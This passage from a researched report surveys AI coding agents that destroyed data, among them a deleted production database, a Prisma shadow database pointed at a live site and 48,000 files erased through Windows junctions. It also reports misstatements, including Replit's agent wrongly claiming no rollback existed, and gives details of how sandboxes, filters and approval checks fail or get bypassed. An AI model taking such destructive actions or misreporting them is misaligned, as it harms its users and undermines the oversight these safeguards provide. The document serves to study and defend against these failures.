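Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including tokens restricted to one project and environment. He says that PocketOS's token had access to the whole account, and concedes that Railway's token-creation page did not make the choice obvious. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway's chief executive likewise told ABC News that the agent had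 a "fully permission API token". Both sides therefore agree that the token had far more power than its purpose required.

Restricting the token to one environment might not have been enough, however. If PocketOS needed to manage domains for its live service, a token for the production environment would still have given the agent access to the production volume. A token that allowed changes to domains but not to storage would have prevented the deletion, whatever the agent intended.

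Nobody established the call's effect, because the identifier did not show whether the volume belonged to the test or the production environment, and nobody had authorized a deletion. The call's arguments did name a delete operation. A filter that recognized the operation could have paused the call for a human decision, but Zhong and colleagues found no built-in filter rules in Cursor. Crane does not say whether Cursor was set to ask before running shell commands, so it is hard to judge how much a prompt would have helped.

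PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding bookings from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered the data from separate disaster backups, about 30 minutes after its chief executive contacted Crane. It also added a 48-hour delay to deletions made through its interface.

### A production database mistaken for a disposable one, July 2026

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian security site SecurityLab, recounts a developer's Reddit post about connecting Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website. The developer let the agent explore the code, run commands and fix problems with the database's structure. Within ten minutes the agent had erased all 22 tables, including the users, the reviews and nearly 130 records of the software tools the site covered.

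The command that did this was `prisma migrate diff`. Prisma is a program that manages the structure of databases, and this command compares two versions of a structure. The comparison needed a disposable second database, called a shadow database, in which Prisma could replay the project's past changes. The agent supplied the address of the production database as the shadow database, so Prisma emptied it and rebuilt the tables from an outdated set of files. Two tables disappeared because those files did not mention them.

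Writing for Prisma, Madden (2026) confirms in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that the program wipes the shadow database at the start of every run, without a prompt. It usually creates and deletes that database itself, but many hosting services do not allow this, so users have to supply an address. The documentation warns against using the same address for the shadow database and the main one. Madden argues that such accidents are failures of the tool more than of the agent, and describes a new version that has no shadow database. Prisma is promoting that version, but removing the argument that sets the shadow database's address would prevent this particular mistake by both people and agents.

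Few safeguards were in place. Antipov blames the lack of isolation, of limited database roles and of manual confirmation. An older Prisma release already refused to run the most destructive commands for agents until a person consented, but this protection depends on knowing which commands are destructive. The command in this incident has a harmless name and does no damage when it is given the right address.

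The developer had authorized work on the database's structure, and the call showed both the command and the address, but not what the command would do. To recognize the danger, a reviewer had to know that Prisma empties the database whose address appears in that position in the command, and that this address belonged to the live site. A harness configured with the production address could have checked for a match automatically. A person shown an approval prompt could easily have missed the danger, especially if they did not know Prisma well. The developer recovered much of the content from backups and copies elsewhere, but the site still needed an unplanned rebuild.

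### 48,000 files deleted through folder links, September 2026

This case closely resembles the invented example of a `build` folder that links to a shared drive. A developer working on Windows asked Claude Code to refresh a mirror, a second copy of a project. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the job was part of repairing software that analyses historical stock-options data, and the agent completed most of its other tasks.

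*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account of the failure. The agent found that an existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so it wrote a replacement to delete the old copy. That copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders. The script followed the junctions and erased the contents of the working project they pointed to, but left the junctions themselves in place.

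The script's log recorded 55,550 files deleted in 103 seconds. According to the developer, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and 48,218 to the live project. The script also damaged the `.git` folder, which holds the project's local history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy in a remote repository. The script had finished by the time the agent reported that it had broken something.

Deleting the old mirror was part of the job, so authorization was not the main problem. The problem was again the action's effect, because no one had established where the folders led. Inspecting the disk would have shown the junctions, and a preview of the deletion should have listed tens of thousands of files from the working project. Reading the command that started the script would have revealed neither, because the agent had put the deletion logic in a separate file.

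Antipov notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not run on Windows without WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux programs. A sandbox would have helped only if it kept the script out of the live project, and many allow writing there because the agent's usual work is editing the project. The local `git` history was the other obvious protection against lost files, but the script could reach it too.

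### What incident reports can show

These reports are good evidence that a failure is possible and of how it happens. They are most convincing when readers can confirm the mechanism without relying on the person who reported the incident. In the July case, Prisma's maker confirms that one misplaced address erases a real database, so the risk exists even if the developer's account is wrong in its details. The evidence for the September case is weaker. Antipov found no independent confirmation of the scale of the loss, and the original Reddit post is no longer online, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. But junctions do lead to other folders, and a script that follows them while deleting would cause this kind of damage.

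Reports can also show how severe an incident was and why. In the three database cases, most or all of the data was recovered because a copy survived the agent's call. In the September case, the developer's local history was lost along with the files. These cases support keeping backups where the agent's account cannot reach them, although four cases chosen for their prominence are not enough to measure how much such backups help.

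Developers can use incident reports to narrow down the conditions that cause a fault. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that the GPT-5.6 model had unexpectedly deleted files. OpenAI found that this happened most often when Codex had full access, with no sandbox and no automatic review. The model would try to change the setting that identifies the user's home directory so that it pointed to a temporary folder, then delete the real home directory by mistake. These details are enough to reproduce and fix the problem, but they don't include the number of sessions in which the same steps caused no harm.

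An agent's explanation of its own behaviour is much weaker evidence than logs of its calls and their results, where someone has kept them. The PocketOS agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment, and Crane treats this reply as a confession. But a language model asked why it did something produces a plausible explanation, which may not match the process that led to the action. Replit's agent was wrong even about whether a rollback existed.

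Secondhand accounts add further errors. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in the organization's incident monitor, refers to "permanent data loss", although Replit recovered the data. Qu and colleagues say the PocketOS deletion happened during a migration, whereas Crane describes a routine task in a test environment. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the July case to 28 July, but one of the articles attached to the entry gives a date in early August, by which time other outlets had covered it. Several articles about a case may also rely on one person's account. SC Media UK's article on the September deletion, for instance, cites TechRadar, which relied on the Reddit post.

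### Why they cannot give a rate

The number of public reports about a product depends on three quantities:

*R* = *N* × *p* × *q*

*N* is the number of sessions people run, *p* is the chance that a session causes harm, and *q* is the chance that someone reports the harm in public. Comparing safety requires *p*, but incident collections provide only *R*, the number of publicly reported harms.

Zhong and colleagues found 97 reports about Claude Code and 61 about Codex. If harm was equally likely to become public for both, and people ran twice as many Claude Code sessions, Codex would have the higher rate of harm per session. With equal numbers of sessions, Claude Code would have the higher rate. But the chance of harm becoming public, *q*, probably differs between the two. A product with an active public issue tracker will collect more reports than one whose users write privately to customer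 support, and a company may never disclose an accident on its internal systems. People are also more likely to write about a lost database than about a file they restored in a minute, so the study's figure of 40% unrecoverable cases probably overstates the share among all accidents.

The same problem affects judgments about safeguards. Auto-approval appears in 80 of the 290 reports, or 28%. Suppose, for simplicity, that each report describes one harmful session and that harmful sessions are equally likely to be reported with or without approval prompts. If users turn prompts off in 10% of sessions, those sessions are about 3.4 times as likely to cause harm as the others. If users turn them off in half of all sessions, those sessions are less than half as likely to cause harm as the others. Removing prompts probably does not make agents safer, but the count alone cannot rule it out. The 52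 reports of failed filters also do not show that filters are useless, because people rarely have a reason to report a bad command that a filter blocked.

Larger collections of incidents have these problems too. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* analysed more than 7,200 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and identified 344 cases of damage by agents in settings relevant to businesses. No outside attacker was involved in 188 of them, which supports the view that agents can do serious damage without an attacker. But 188 out of 344 is a share of the cases that Cyera found and chose to include, so it does not measure how often agents cause damage in use. Cyera also sells data-security products, including tools for monitoring AI, so it has a commercial interest in both the category and the count.

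Unlike incident reports, controlled experiments record the total number of runs. Qu and colleagues ran agents about 7,500 times on 500 prepared scenarios, so they could calculate how often the agents took overeager actions. These rates do not apply directly to everyday use, because the experiment included only scenarios in which a careless agent would do more harm than a cautious one.

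## Sandboxes in use: what they contain and what they let through

A sandbox limits what a command can reach, so it doesn't depend on predicting the command's effect the way a command filter does. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* distinguishes approval, which determines whether an action can run without confirmation, from sandboxing, which determines which resources a process can use while it runs. The sandbox's limits also apply to every program the command starts, including a script the agent has just written.

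Suppose a sandbox allows writing only inside the project, and a program tries to delete the files in `build`. If `build` is a link to a shared drive, the deletion fails, because the operating system checks each file's real location when the program tries to change it. Nobody needs to inspect the link first, and there is no gap between the check and the deletion in which the link could change. But if `build` is an ordinary folder, the sandbox allows the deletion whether or not the user asked for it.

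The user may also be less likely to notice that deletion, because harnesses tend to prompt less when a sandbox is on. OpenAI's *Sandbox* presents this as a benefit, since people who see fewer routine prompts are less likely to tire of them. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026), which describes the product as of 12 November 2026, reports that Claude Code runs most sandboxed commands without a prompt by default. Deleting a critical path still goes through the normal permission check.

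### How a sandbox limits reach

Sandboxes for agents combine several kinds of restriction:

- **File views.** The program sees only chosen folders, some of them read-only. Other folders appear not to exist.
- **Kernel access rules.** The kernel, the core of the operating system, refuses certain operations on files or certain requests from programs.
- **Process isolation.** The program cannot see or interfere with other programs running on the machine.
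- **Network restrictions.** The program has no connection, or its traffic goes through a proxy that passes on requests only to permitted addresses.

Landlock is a Linux kernel feature that restricts what a program can access. Before running a command, the harness lists the folders the command may use and what it may do in each. The kernel then blocks any other access of the kinds the rules cover, both for the command and for any program it starts, and neither can loosen the rules afterwards.

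Bubblewrap is a small Linux program that runs a command with its own view of the filesystem. The harness might give the command write access to the project folder, read-only access to the system's programs and no access to other files. Bubblewrap can also hide other processes and remove the network connection.

A container uses similar kernel features but comes with its own programs and system files, called an image. When Gemini CLI runs in a Docker container, for example, it works in a separate Linux system where the user's project folder appears at its usual path. The container still shares the host computer's kernel. The container runtime gVisor reduces that dependence by handling the container's requests in a second kernel, and a virtual machine has its own kernel. Anthropic describes a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation among the options for Claude Code.

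On a Mac, most of these harnesses use Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandbox.

### Which harnesses turn a sandbox on

Current documentation shows large differences in what a user gets without changing any settings.

| Harness | Sandbox | Mechanism on Linux | When a command needs more access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | On by default | Bubblewrap and seccomp, a kernel filter on programs' requests | Asks the user, or a reviewer model if the user has chosen one |
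| Cursor | On in the recommended mode, for shell commands that can run in it | Landlock, with Bubblewrap as a fallback | A classifier reviews a run outside the sandbox |
| Claude Code | Optional | Bubblewrap | Can retry outside the sandbox, subject to permission rules |
| Copilot CLI | Optional | Bubblewrap | Can ask the user to approve a run outside the sandbox |
| Gemini CLI | Optional for the whole program | Docker, Podman, gVisor or LXC containers | Asks the user to grant the extra permission for that run |
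| OpenCode | None | None | Does not apply |

These details change quickly. Willison's *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (November 2025) found that Codex used Landlock for files and seccomp for the network. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* now says Codex moved to Bubblewrap in version 0.115. Cursor's *Run Modes* dates its recommended mode, Auto-review, to 29 May 2026. GitHub (2026) announced a public preview of Copilot's sandboxes on 2 June, and its *Configuring local sandbox settings* says local sandboxing in the Copilot desktop app is off by default. OpenCode's security policy, quoted in the forum page *Does opencode support sandboxing?*, describes its permission prompts as a way to keep users aware of what the agent is doing and recommends a container or virtual machine for isolation.

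A sandbox that is on by default may still let commands run outside it. When a command fails because of a restriction, Cursor's agent can retry it outside the sandbox, and the user may not be prompted if the classifier approves. Copilot CLI offers the user a similar retry, which an organization can disable. According to Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*, Gemini CLI instead shows the user which folders or network access the command needs and adds only those permissions for that run.

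The sandbox software can also be missing or misconfigured. If Bubblewrap is not installed, Codex tries a bundled helper and warns the user at startup if the helper cannot create the necessary isolation. Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime, which can wrap all of Claude Code, does not start if its settings file is invalid. If the file is missing, the runtime starts with strict defaults, so Anthropic warns that a clean start does not prove that the user's settings loaded.

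Many of these sandboxes cover shell commands but not other tools. Claude Code's built-in file tools run outside its command sandbox, as do local tool servers and hooks (commands the harness runs automatically at set points). The file tools still follow their own permission rules, but a local tool server has the user's full access. Anthropic therefore says the command sandbox alone is not enough for unattended work, and recommends running the whole program inside a container, a virtual machine or its own sandbox runtime. VS Code's built-in file tools also run outside its sandbox.

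### One task and three permissions

A hypothetical task shows how a useful sandbox acquires exceptions. A developer asks an agent to make an online shop accept price lists in a new format. The agent needs to download a package that reads spreadsheets, run tests against a database on the developer's computer, and add the new format to `formats.json`, which is in a folder that several projects share. At first, the sandbox allows writing only in the project's folder and has no network access.

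The agent runs `npm install`, which fetches JavaScript packages from an online registry, and the sandbox blocks the connection. In Codex, the developer can turn the network on, which allows connections to any public address, or turn on a proxy as well and permit only the registry's address. Either choice restores the download but also lets the package's installation script run. That script can change the project's files or send anything it can read to a permitted site that accepts uploads.

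A short list of allowed sites gives an agent fewer places to send data. Cursor's list includes many common developer sites, so a package download would probably work without a request for approval, but it also includes GitHub and several cloud storage services, where an agent could send data. Codex's cloud version installs the specified packages while the network is available, then removes the environment's secrets and by default disconnects the network before the agent starts work. This is safer for packages the developer knows about in advance, but it doesn't help when the agent discovers halfway through that it needs another one.

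**The test database.** The tests fail because they cannot connect to the database, which is on the same computer. In Codex's network proxy, a rule that permits every public site does not cover local or private addresses. An exact rule for `localhost`, the computer's name for itself, lets the tests connect. The agent can then also erase every table in the test database if its login allows that, and it may reach other services on the computer unless something limits the rule to one port.

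With this permission, the sandbox still can't reach a production database on another server, so if a settings file contains the production address by mistake, as could easily happen with Prisma's shadow database, the connection fails. A broader permission for all private addresses might remove that protection, because company databases often use private addresses.

The agent can now finish everything except the change to `formats.json`, a shared file outside the project. When Gemini CLI runs in a container, it can reach only the project unless the developer adds other folders. An added folder is read-only by default, so the agent could read the existing formats but not add one. In Copilot CLI, one command grants read and write access to a whole folder for the current session. Write access in either tool would let the agent finish the task, but if it covers the shared folder, it also puts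 other projects' files at risk. The developer could avoid granting that access by copying the file into the project, then checking the finished version and copying it back.

The permissions can also be riskier together than separately. Suppose the shared folder contains a supplier's confidential prices. Reading them does little harm while the network is closed, and opening the package registry is less risky if the agent can read only public code. With both permissions, a malicious package may be able to read the prices and send them out.

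Harnesses differ in how they handle this risk by default. Copilot CLI limits which folders a sandboxed command can read but leaves internet access on, according to GitHub's *Using local sandboxing*. Cursor normally allows reading outside the project but limits network access, and since October 2026 it has offered a stricter setting for reads. Zed also lets terminal commands read most of the filesystem. Gemini CLI's default profile on a Mac restricts writes but allows broad reading and network access, so it protects better against deletion than against leaks.

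The developer could also run each blocked command outside the sandbox. This restores all three parts of the task with no configuration, but it gives the command the same access as the developer's account. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* recommends allowing the specific path or destination instead. That takes more effort, so a developer in the middle of a task has a reason to choose the quicker option.

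### Why people turn sandboxes off

In its account of Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuration. Zhong and colleagues found sandbox problems in 41 of their 290 reports, including blocked access to a graphics processor. They note that repeated offers to rerun failed commands without protection lead some users to disable the sandbox altogether.

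Some sandbox problems have workarounds, but users first have to recognize that the sandbox is the cause, which is hard. On Linux, Cursor's sandbox runs a program under a different user ID than usual, so a script that passes this ID to Docker can create files with the wrong owner. In Copilot CLI, blocking a `.env` file that does not exist yet makes the harness create a folder with that name, which can cause problems for programs that later expect a file. Copilot's protection for login credentials also fails with tools that accept only particular security certificates.

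### Damage inside the boundary

The agent usually has to edit the project, which is also what the user most wants to keep. Making the whole project read-only would protect it but would prevent most of the agent's work, so harnesses protect selected parts instead. Codex makes the `.git` folder read-only by default, so a command that erases the working files should leave the committed history intact. Such a rule might have saved the developer's local history in the September 2026 deletion. It cannot save uncommitted work, and the agent needs extra permission to make a commit. Copilot CLI leaves Git's records writable.

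Docker's sandbox is a virtual machine. In clone mode, the agent works on a private copy of the project while the user's original stays read-only, so a mistaken deletion affects only the copy. In direct mode, the agent edits the user's own files and can delete them.

### Credentials that reach beyond the machine

A sandbox controls what happens on one computer, but a command run inside it can still change other systems if it has the credentials. Anthropic's internal incident log includes one case in which an agent deleted branches from a remote Git server and another in which an agent tried to change the structure of a production database. A sandbox allows both actions if it permits the connection and provides the credentials. Restricting the network to approved services does not solve this, because a service that provides data may also accept deletions and deployments.

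Some harnesses keep credentials out of the sandbox. Copilot CLI gives sandboxed commands placeholders for Git and GitHub logins, and a local proxy substitutes the real ones only when a request goes to an approved address. Docker similarly keeps keys on the host computer and adds them to outgoing requests. A malicious script therefore cannot copy the keys, but it can still use them through the proxy. Soldani describes the similar feature in Claude Code as "a grant of use, not a redaction". If the login has permission to delete a remote branch, hiding the login does not prevent the deletion.

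The permissions on the credential therefore matter as much as the sandbox. A sandbox could have stopped the PocketOS agent from reading the unrelated file where it found the token. But once the agent had the token and a connection to the hosting provider, only the provider could have limited what the agent did with it.

### Flaws in the isolation software

The software that enforces a sandbox's boundary can have flaws. A flaw in runc, which many container systems use to run containers, could give a specially prepared container access to the host's files (CVE-2024-21626). runc's developers have since patched it. Using a sandbox therefore includes keeping this software up to date, and a second layer of isolation can help if the first fails.

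### Measured protection and cost

IsolateGPT, an early research system, provided one of the first measurements of the overhead isolation adds to an agent. It dealt with agents that combine third-party apps, such as an email app and a travel app, and did not focus on shell commands. According to Rashidi, it separated the apps and let them interact only through defined interfaces that required permission. In tests, it protected against compromised apps, data theft and unintended changes to the system, with an overhead below 30% on most queries.

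That figure is a poor guide to the overhead of a shell sandbox, which isolates commands instead of apps. Anthropic rates the performance overhead of its sandbox runtime as very low, and Google describes container overhead as minimal after the first build. Both are general descriptions by companies that make the tools. Neither includes the extra time people spend on settings and failed commands, which may matter more than the computing time.

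Some later research improves the isolated environment. DeltaBox can save and restore an agent's environment in a few milliseconds by storing only what has changed. Another system treats an agent's actions as units that it can reverse. In its own evaluation, it reportedly intercepted every high-risk command and reversed every action it needed to. ceLLMate restricts browser agents at the network layer.

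Researchers have developed access controls that give agents narrower permissions. AgentBound derives permissions for tool servers from their source code. PORTICO withdraws a permission when the subtask that needed it ends. In the price-list example, it could close the connection to the package registry as soon as the download finished, before the agent opened the confidential folder. The Open Agent Passport checks each tool call against a policy before it runs. With a strict policy, the attackers' success rate fell from 74.6% to 0%, although this result assumes nobody has compromised the software that applies the policy.

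A developer choosing between these approaches cannot compare their results directly, because IsolateGPT's overhead, the reversible system's interception rate and the Open Agent Passport's attack rate measure different things, on different tasks and against different dangers. A policy can also reach a 0% attack rate by refusing nearly everything, so a low rate means little without a count of the legitimate tasks that still succeed.

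Rashidi's July 2026 survey covers 39 papers, including five that propose or evaluate ways to isolate an agent and six that concern access control. It finds that these papers test their systems against attackers but almost never compare them with one another on a shared benchmark. A useful benchmark would run the same agent on the same tasks under each system, including some tasks that need unusual access and some in which a normal-looking step causes harm. It would record the damage, the tasks completed, the delay and the number of times a person had to intervene.

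The survey may have missed some comparisons because Rashidi checked each paper's main contribution against its abstract page, which may not mention every experiment. Even so, the reported results do not show whether a developer with limited time would gain more from a stronger sandbox or from narrower permissions.

### Is it enough to limit the damage?

A defender of sandboxing can accept most of these limits and reply that a sandbox only needs to keep the worst result tolerable, even if some bad actions still happen. The blog Arrange Act Assert makes a version of this argument. A person who approves `npm install` judges the command on the screen, but the agent goes on to act on whatever comes next. A sandbox limits what the whole chain of commands can reach, including steps nobody foresaw when the first one began.

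This is a good argument when everything inside the boundary is replaceable. Suppose an agent works on a copy of a project in a disposable container, with no login keys and no network. If the container works as intended, the worst the agent can do is waste the session and destroy the copy. The developer can accept that risk without knowing which commands the agent will run, so the limits that Rice's theorem places on predicting a program's behaviour no longer matter much. Sakkinen, writing on the Linux kernel community's social network, similarly recommends a detailed sandbox to protect the user's home folder, inside a container whose system files the user can throw away. He expects some damage eventually, so he plans for recovery as well as prevention.

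A sandbox offers weaker protection when it contains the only copy of a week's work or a key to a production system. It still limits the damage, but the largest loss it allows may be more than the user can accept. To find that limit, an assessor has to count the folders the agent can write to and every remote system its credentials can change. The harness can usually list the folders, but what a credential permits depends on settings at the service that issued it.

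## System experiments: dry runs, staged changes and undo

Previewing a call's effect before it becomes permanent may prevent damage that a sandbox would allow. Some programs have a dry-run option that lists what they would do. A language model can predict the outcome of a call without running it. Staging runs the call but keeps its changes separate until someone accepts them.

### A program's own dry run

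The program `make` runs steps that a project defines in its Makefile. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two projects in which the user asks an agent to remove the generated files and recompile. In both, the agent proposes `make clean && make`. The `clean` steps delete only the `build` folder in one project, but they delete the source code and the `.git` folder in the other.

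With the option `-n`, `make` prints the commands it would run instead of running them. Here `make -n clean` would reveal the difference if the deletion commands are in the Makefile itself. If the Makefile calls a script that does the deleting, the dry run shows only the call, because `make` doesn't simulate the programs it starts. GNU make, a widely used version, still runs certain steps during a dry run if the Makefile marks them to be run, which helps projects that call `make` from within `make`.

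A dry run is therefore most informative when the program does the risky work itself. Many programs have no dry-run option, and a script that the agent has just written has one only if the agent added it. The agent that deleted 48,000 files in September 2026 had made a mistake about folder links, and a preview written by the same agent could have repeated it. A command with a harmless purpose can still do damage, as the Prisma accident showed.

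### Predictions by a language model

ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, let researchers give an agent a risky task, such as moving money or unlocking a door, and have a language model make up each tool's response. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) used ToolEmu's 144 test cases, which cover 36 sets of tools, to compare 12 newer models. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) puts ToolEmu's false positive rate at 31.2%. A false positive here is a reported failure that would not have been valid with real tools, not a harmless call that a check blocks.

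ToolEmu was a way to test agents, so an invented response was useful if it was realistic. A preview has a harder job, because it has to match what will happen on a particular system. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, measured how well models do this on 400 tool calls from 167 simulated systems, such as one that manages investment funds. For each call, the test worked as follows:

1. The model received the system's complete state *s*, the tool call and the tool's program code.
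2. It predicted the tool's reply and listed every change the call would make to *s*.
3. The researchers' software applied those changes to *s* and compared the result with *s′*, the state that the real tool had produced.

A predicted state counted as correct only if it matched *s′* exactly. All seven models were right at least 97% of the time when a call changed nothing, but their accuracy fell sharply when a call changed something. DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted the correct state for 22% of calls that made one or two changes, 8.5% of those that made three to six, and 4% of those that made seven to twelve.

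The same model predicted the tool's reply correctly for 80% of the calls with one or two changes. So a predicted reply can look right while the predicted state is wrong, and a preview is useful mainly for the state. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, give the example of deleting a file, which may print nothing and become visible only when a later command tries to read the file. Their simulator therefore keeps a separate record of the state and updates it after each action. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) includes a benchmark that checks whether predicted responses, including those of a terminal, are accurate and consistent with earlier steps. Both projects simulate environments for agents to work in, so they don't directly test previews for oversight.

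Liu and colleagues' standard is strict, since one wrong value makes the whole state wrong, even if it is a clock time that the model had no way to know. The seven models also answered without first reasoning step by step, and a small model that the researchers trained for this task outperformed all of them. A reviewer rarely needs the exact final state and may only need to know, for example, that a command will delete the source code.

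### Predicted and observed effects compared

Wu and colleagues tested whether predictions are good enough for that purpose. Their system, Caper, checks each shell command by running it:

1. Caper takes a snapshot, a saved copy of the state, of the container in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network disconnected and records what the command does.
3. It condenses the record into a short report of changed files, attempted connections, output and reads of sensitive files.
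4. A separate language model, the approver, compares the report with the user's request.
5. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the new state and gives the agent the output. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

For the comparison, the researchers built 102 tasks in which the user asks for something routine, such as a deployment, but the project's own tool also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. Each task has a harmless counterpart with the same request and command but a safe version of the tool. An approver that sees only the conversation and the command cannot reliably tell the two apart.

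In one version of the test, a model read the files the command refers to and then predicted the command's effects. In another, the approver saw the effects Caper had observed.

| What the approver saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

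Predictions prevented about as much harm as observation (the difference between 3.9% and 7.8% is only four tasks), but they did not reduce needless blocking. The approver was still uncertain after reading a prediction, especially when the tool was a compiled program whose code the predicting model could not read. The approver blocked every harmless twin that involved such a tool. Observation removed most of this uncertainty, and the approver then blocked only one of the 102 harmless twins.

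The benefit depends on how well the approver uses the evidence. When the approver was a weaker model, showing it the observed effects cut needless blocking from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. On SABER, a benchmark of more varied work in which routine requests can lead to harm, Caper reduced harmful outcomes from 19.7% to 6.7% of tasks. But the share of tasks completed safely also fell, from 57.4% to 48.6%, because the agent more often declined or stopped to ask.

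Running the command takes little extra time. The snapshot and recording add about half a second to an allowed command. For a blocked command, restoring the snapshot brings the total to about 1.5 seconds. The approver's median decision time is longer, at 3.2 seconds.

### How YoloFS works

Caper decides whether to keep a command's changes as soon as the command finishes. YoloFS, which Zhong and colleagues designed in response to their 290 incident reports, lets the agent continue and leaves the final decision to the user. This Linux filesystem sits between the agent and the computer's ordinary filesystem, and covers all the files the agent can reach, including those outside the project.

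**Staging.** When a command opens an existing file to change it, YoloFS copies the file and directs the change to the copy. When a command deletes a file, YoloFS hides it from the agent but leaves the original on disk. The agent's later commands run against the altered files, as they would after a normal edit. The agent cannot commit its changes to the real filesystem. At the end of the session, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed, and can commit the changes, discard them or leave them for later.

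**Snapshots.** YoloFS records every change in a journal and by default adds a marker after each command. It then shows the agent what that command changed. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier marker, and YoloFS reconstructs the files as they were then. It also keeps the abandoned changes, so the agent can restore them if going back was a mistake.

This differs from relying on Git, which many developers already use to reverse an agent's edits. Git records only the files the user has told it to track, and these often exclude large files and files containing passwords. Its history is also stored in an ordinary folder that the agent can damage, as happened in the September deletion.

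**Permission requests.** Undoing a command cannot reverse its reading of a secret, so YoloFS checks access to sensitive files when a program tries to open them. Each folder or file has one of five rules: allow all access, forbid all access, allow only reading, ask before any access, or allow reading but ask before a change. A folder's rule applies to everything inside it unless a more specific rule exists. When a rule requires asking, YoloFS pauses the program and shows the user the file, the type of access and the program's name. If the user does not answer in time, YoloFS refuses access.

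The user therefore decides whether a program can open a specific file, instead of guessing which files a command might open. A saved answer applies to that file whatever command the agent uses next. Users can also change the rules during a session, whereas some sandboxes in current harnesses have to restart before they can grant more access.

### One build command in YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues return to their example of a malicious package whose build script goes after the user's private login key. With YoloFS in place, the agent runs `cargo build`, which compiles projects written in the programming language Rust, and the following happens:

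1. The build starts without a prompt, because YoloFS does not ask for approval of commands.
2. The malicious script tries to open the login key in the user's home folder. YoloFS asks before access to that folder by default, so it pauses the script and shows the user which file it wants to read.
3. The user refuses, and the script never receives the key.
4. The build's changes to files go into the staging area, so the real files stay as they were.
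5. When the command ends, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent both the staged changes and the refused request.
6. The agent recognizes the attack, returns to the snapshot from before the build and tries again with a different package.
7. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and the access decisions, then commits the work.

The protection still depends on the user realizing that a build has no reason to read a login key, and on the agent recognizing the remaining changes as suspicious. If the agent does not, the changes stay in the staging area until the user reviews them.

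### How well YoloFS worked

Zhong and colleagues tested the judgment of Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect. The harmful code was in a readable script, behind a Makefile, behind several layers of scripts or in a compiled program. They gave the agent no special instruction to look for damage.

Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. In the remaining task, it examined the compiled program and asked the user before running it. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and restored the earlier state in 8 tasks. In one of these, the agent thought it unusual that a code-checking tool had deleted two files.

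In the remaining three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. In the first, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, and the agent took the deletion for a normal part of deployment. In the second, an installation script replaced the project's settings and its `.env` file with standard values, which the agent considered safe and expected. In the third, the agent accepted changes to two settings files made by a tool that was supposed to correct them. The preview showed the effects accurately each time, but the agent misjudged whether the user would want them.

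YoloFS kept all these changes away from the real files, so a user could still have rejected them. The test involved no users, however, so it does not show how often they would have. It also covered only 11 tasks. With 8 successes, the true success rate on similar tasks could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 90%.

Wu and colleagues later tested the same approach on their 102 dangerous tasks, with a different model as the agent. They recreated the summaries and undo commands that YoloFS gives an agent, but left out its permission requests and the user's final review. In 35.3% of the tasks, the files that the agent would have handed to the user were still damaged, compared with 71.6% for the same model with no approval step. The result depended mostly on whether the agent used the undo commands. Harm remained in 3 of the 66 tasks where it used them and in 33 of the 36 where it didn't.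 Caper's result of 7.8% suggests that a separate approver can catch damage that the agent overlooks, although the final review in YoloFS would give the user another chance to catch it.

Zhong and colleagues also ran 112 routine tasks to find out whether YoloFS would get in the way. Each task was a single operation, such as copying or deleting a file, inside or outside the project. Software took the place of the user and approved every request, choosing "don't ask again" where it could.

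| Setup | Tasks completed | Average requests to the user per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex CLI | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot CLI | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved the number of interruptions in Claude Code without reducing its success rate. Most of the reduction came from work inside the project, where Claude Code prompted the user 0.8 times per task without YoloFS and never with it. Codex did equally well by running commands in its sandbox and prompting the user only when a command had to run outside it. But the count includes only prompts that hold up the agent, not the time a YoloFS user spends on the final review. A one-step task also involves far fewer changes than a day's programming.

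In a test based on real work on the Linux kernel, the filesystem itself ran about as fast as the ordinary one, except that it took an extra 3.5 seconds at the end to commit more than 100,000 files.

### DeltaBox and fast rollback

Restoring files does not reset running programs. A program may still hold a file's contents from before the restore in memory and keep using them. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by saving files and memory together.

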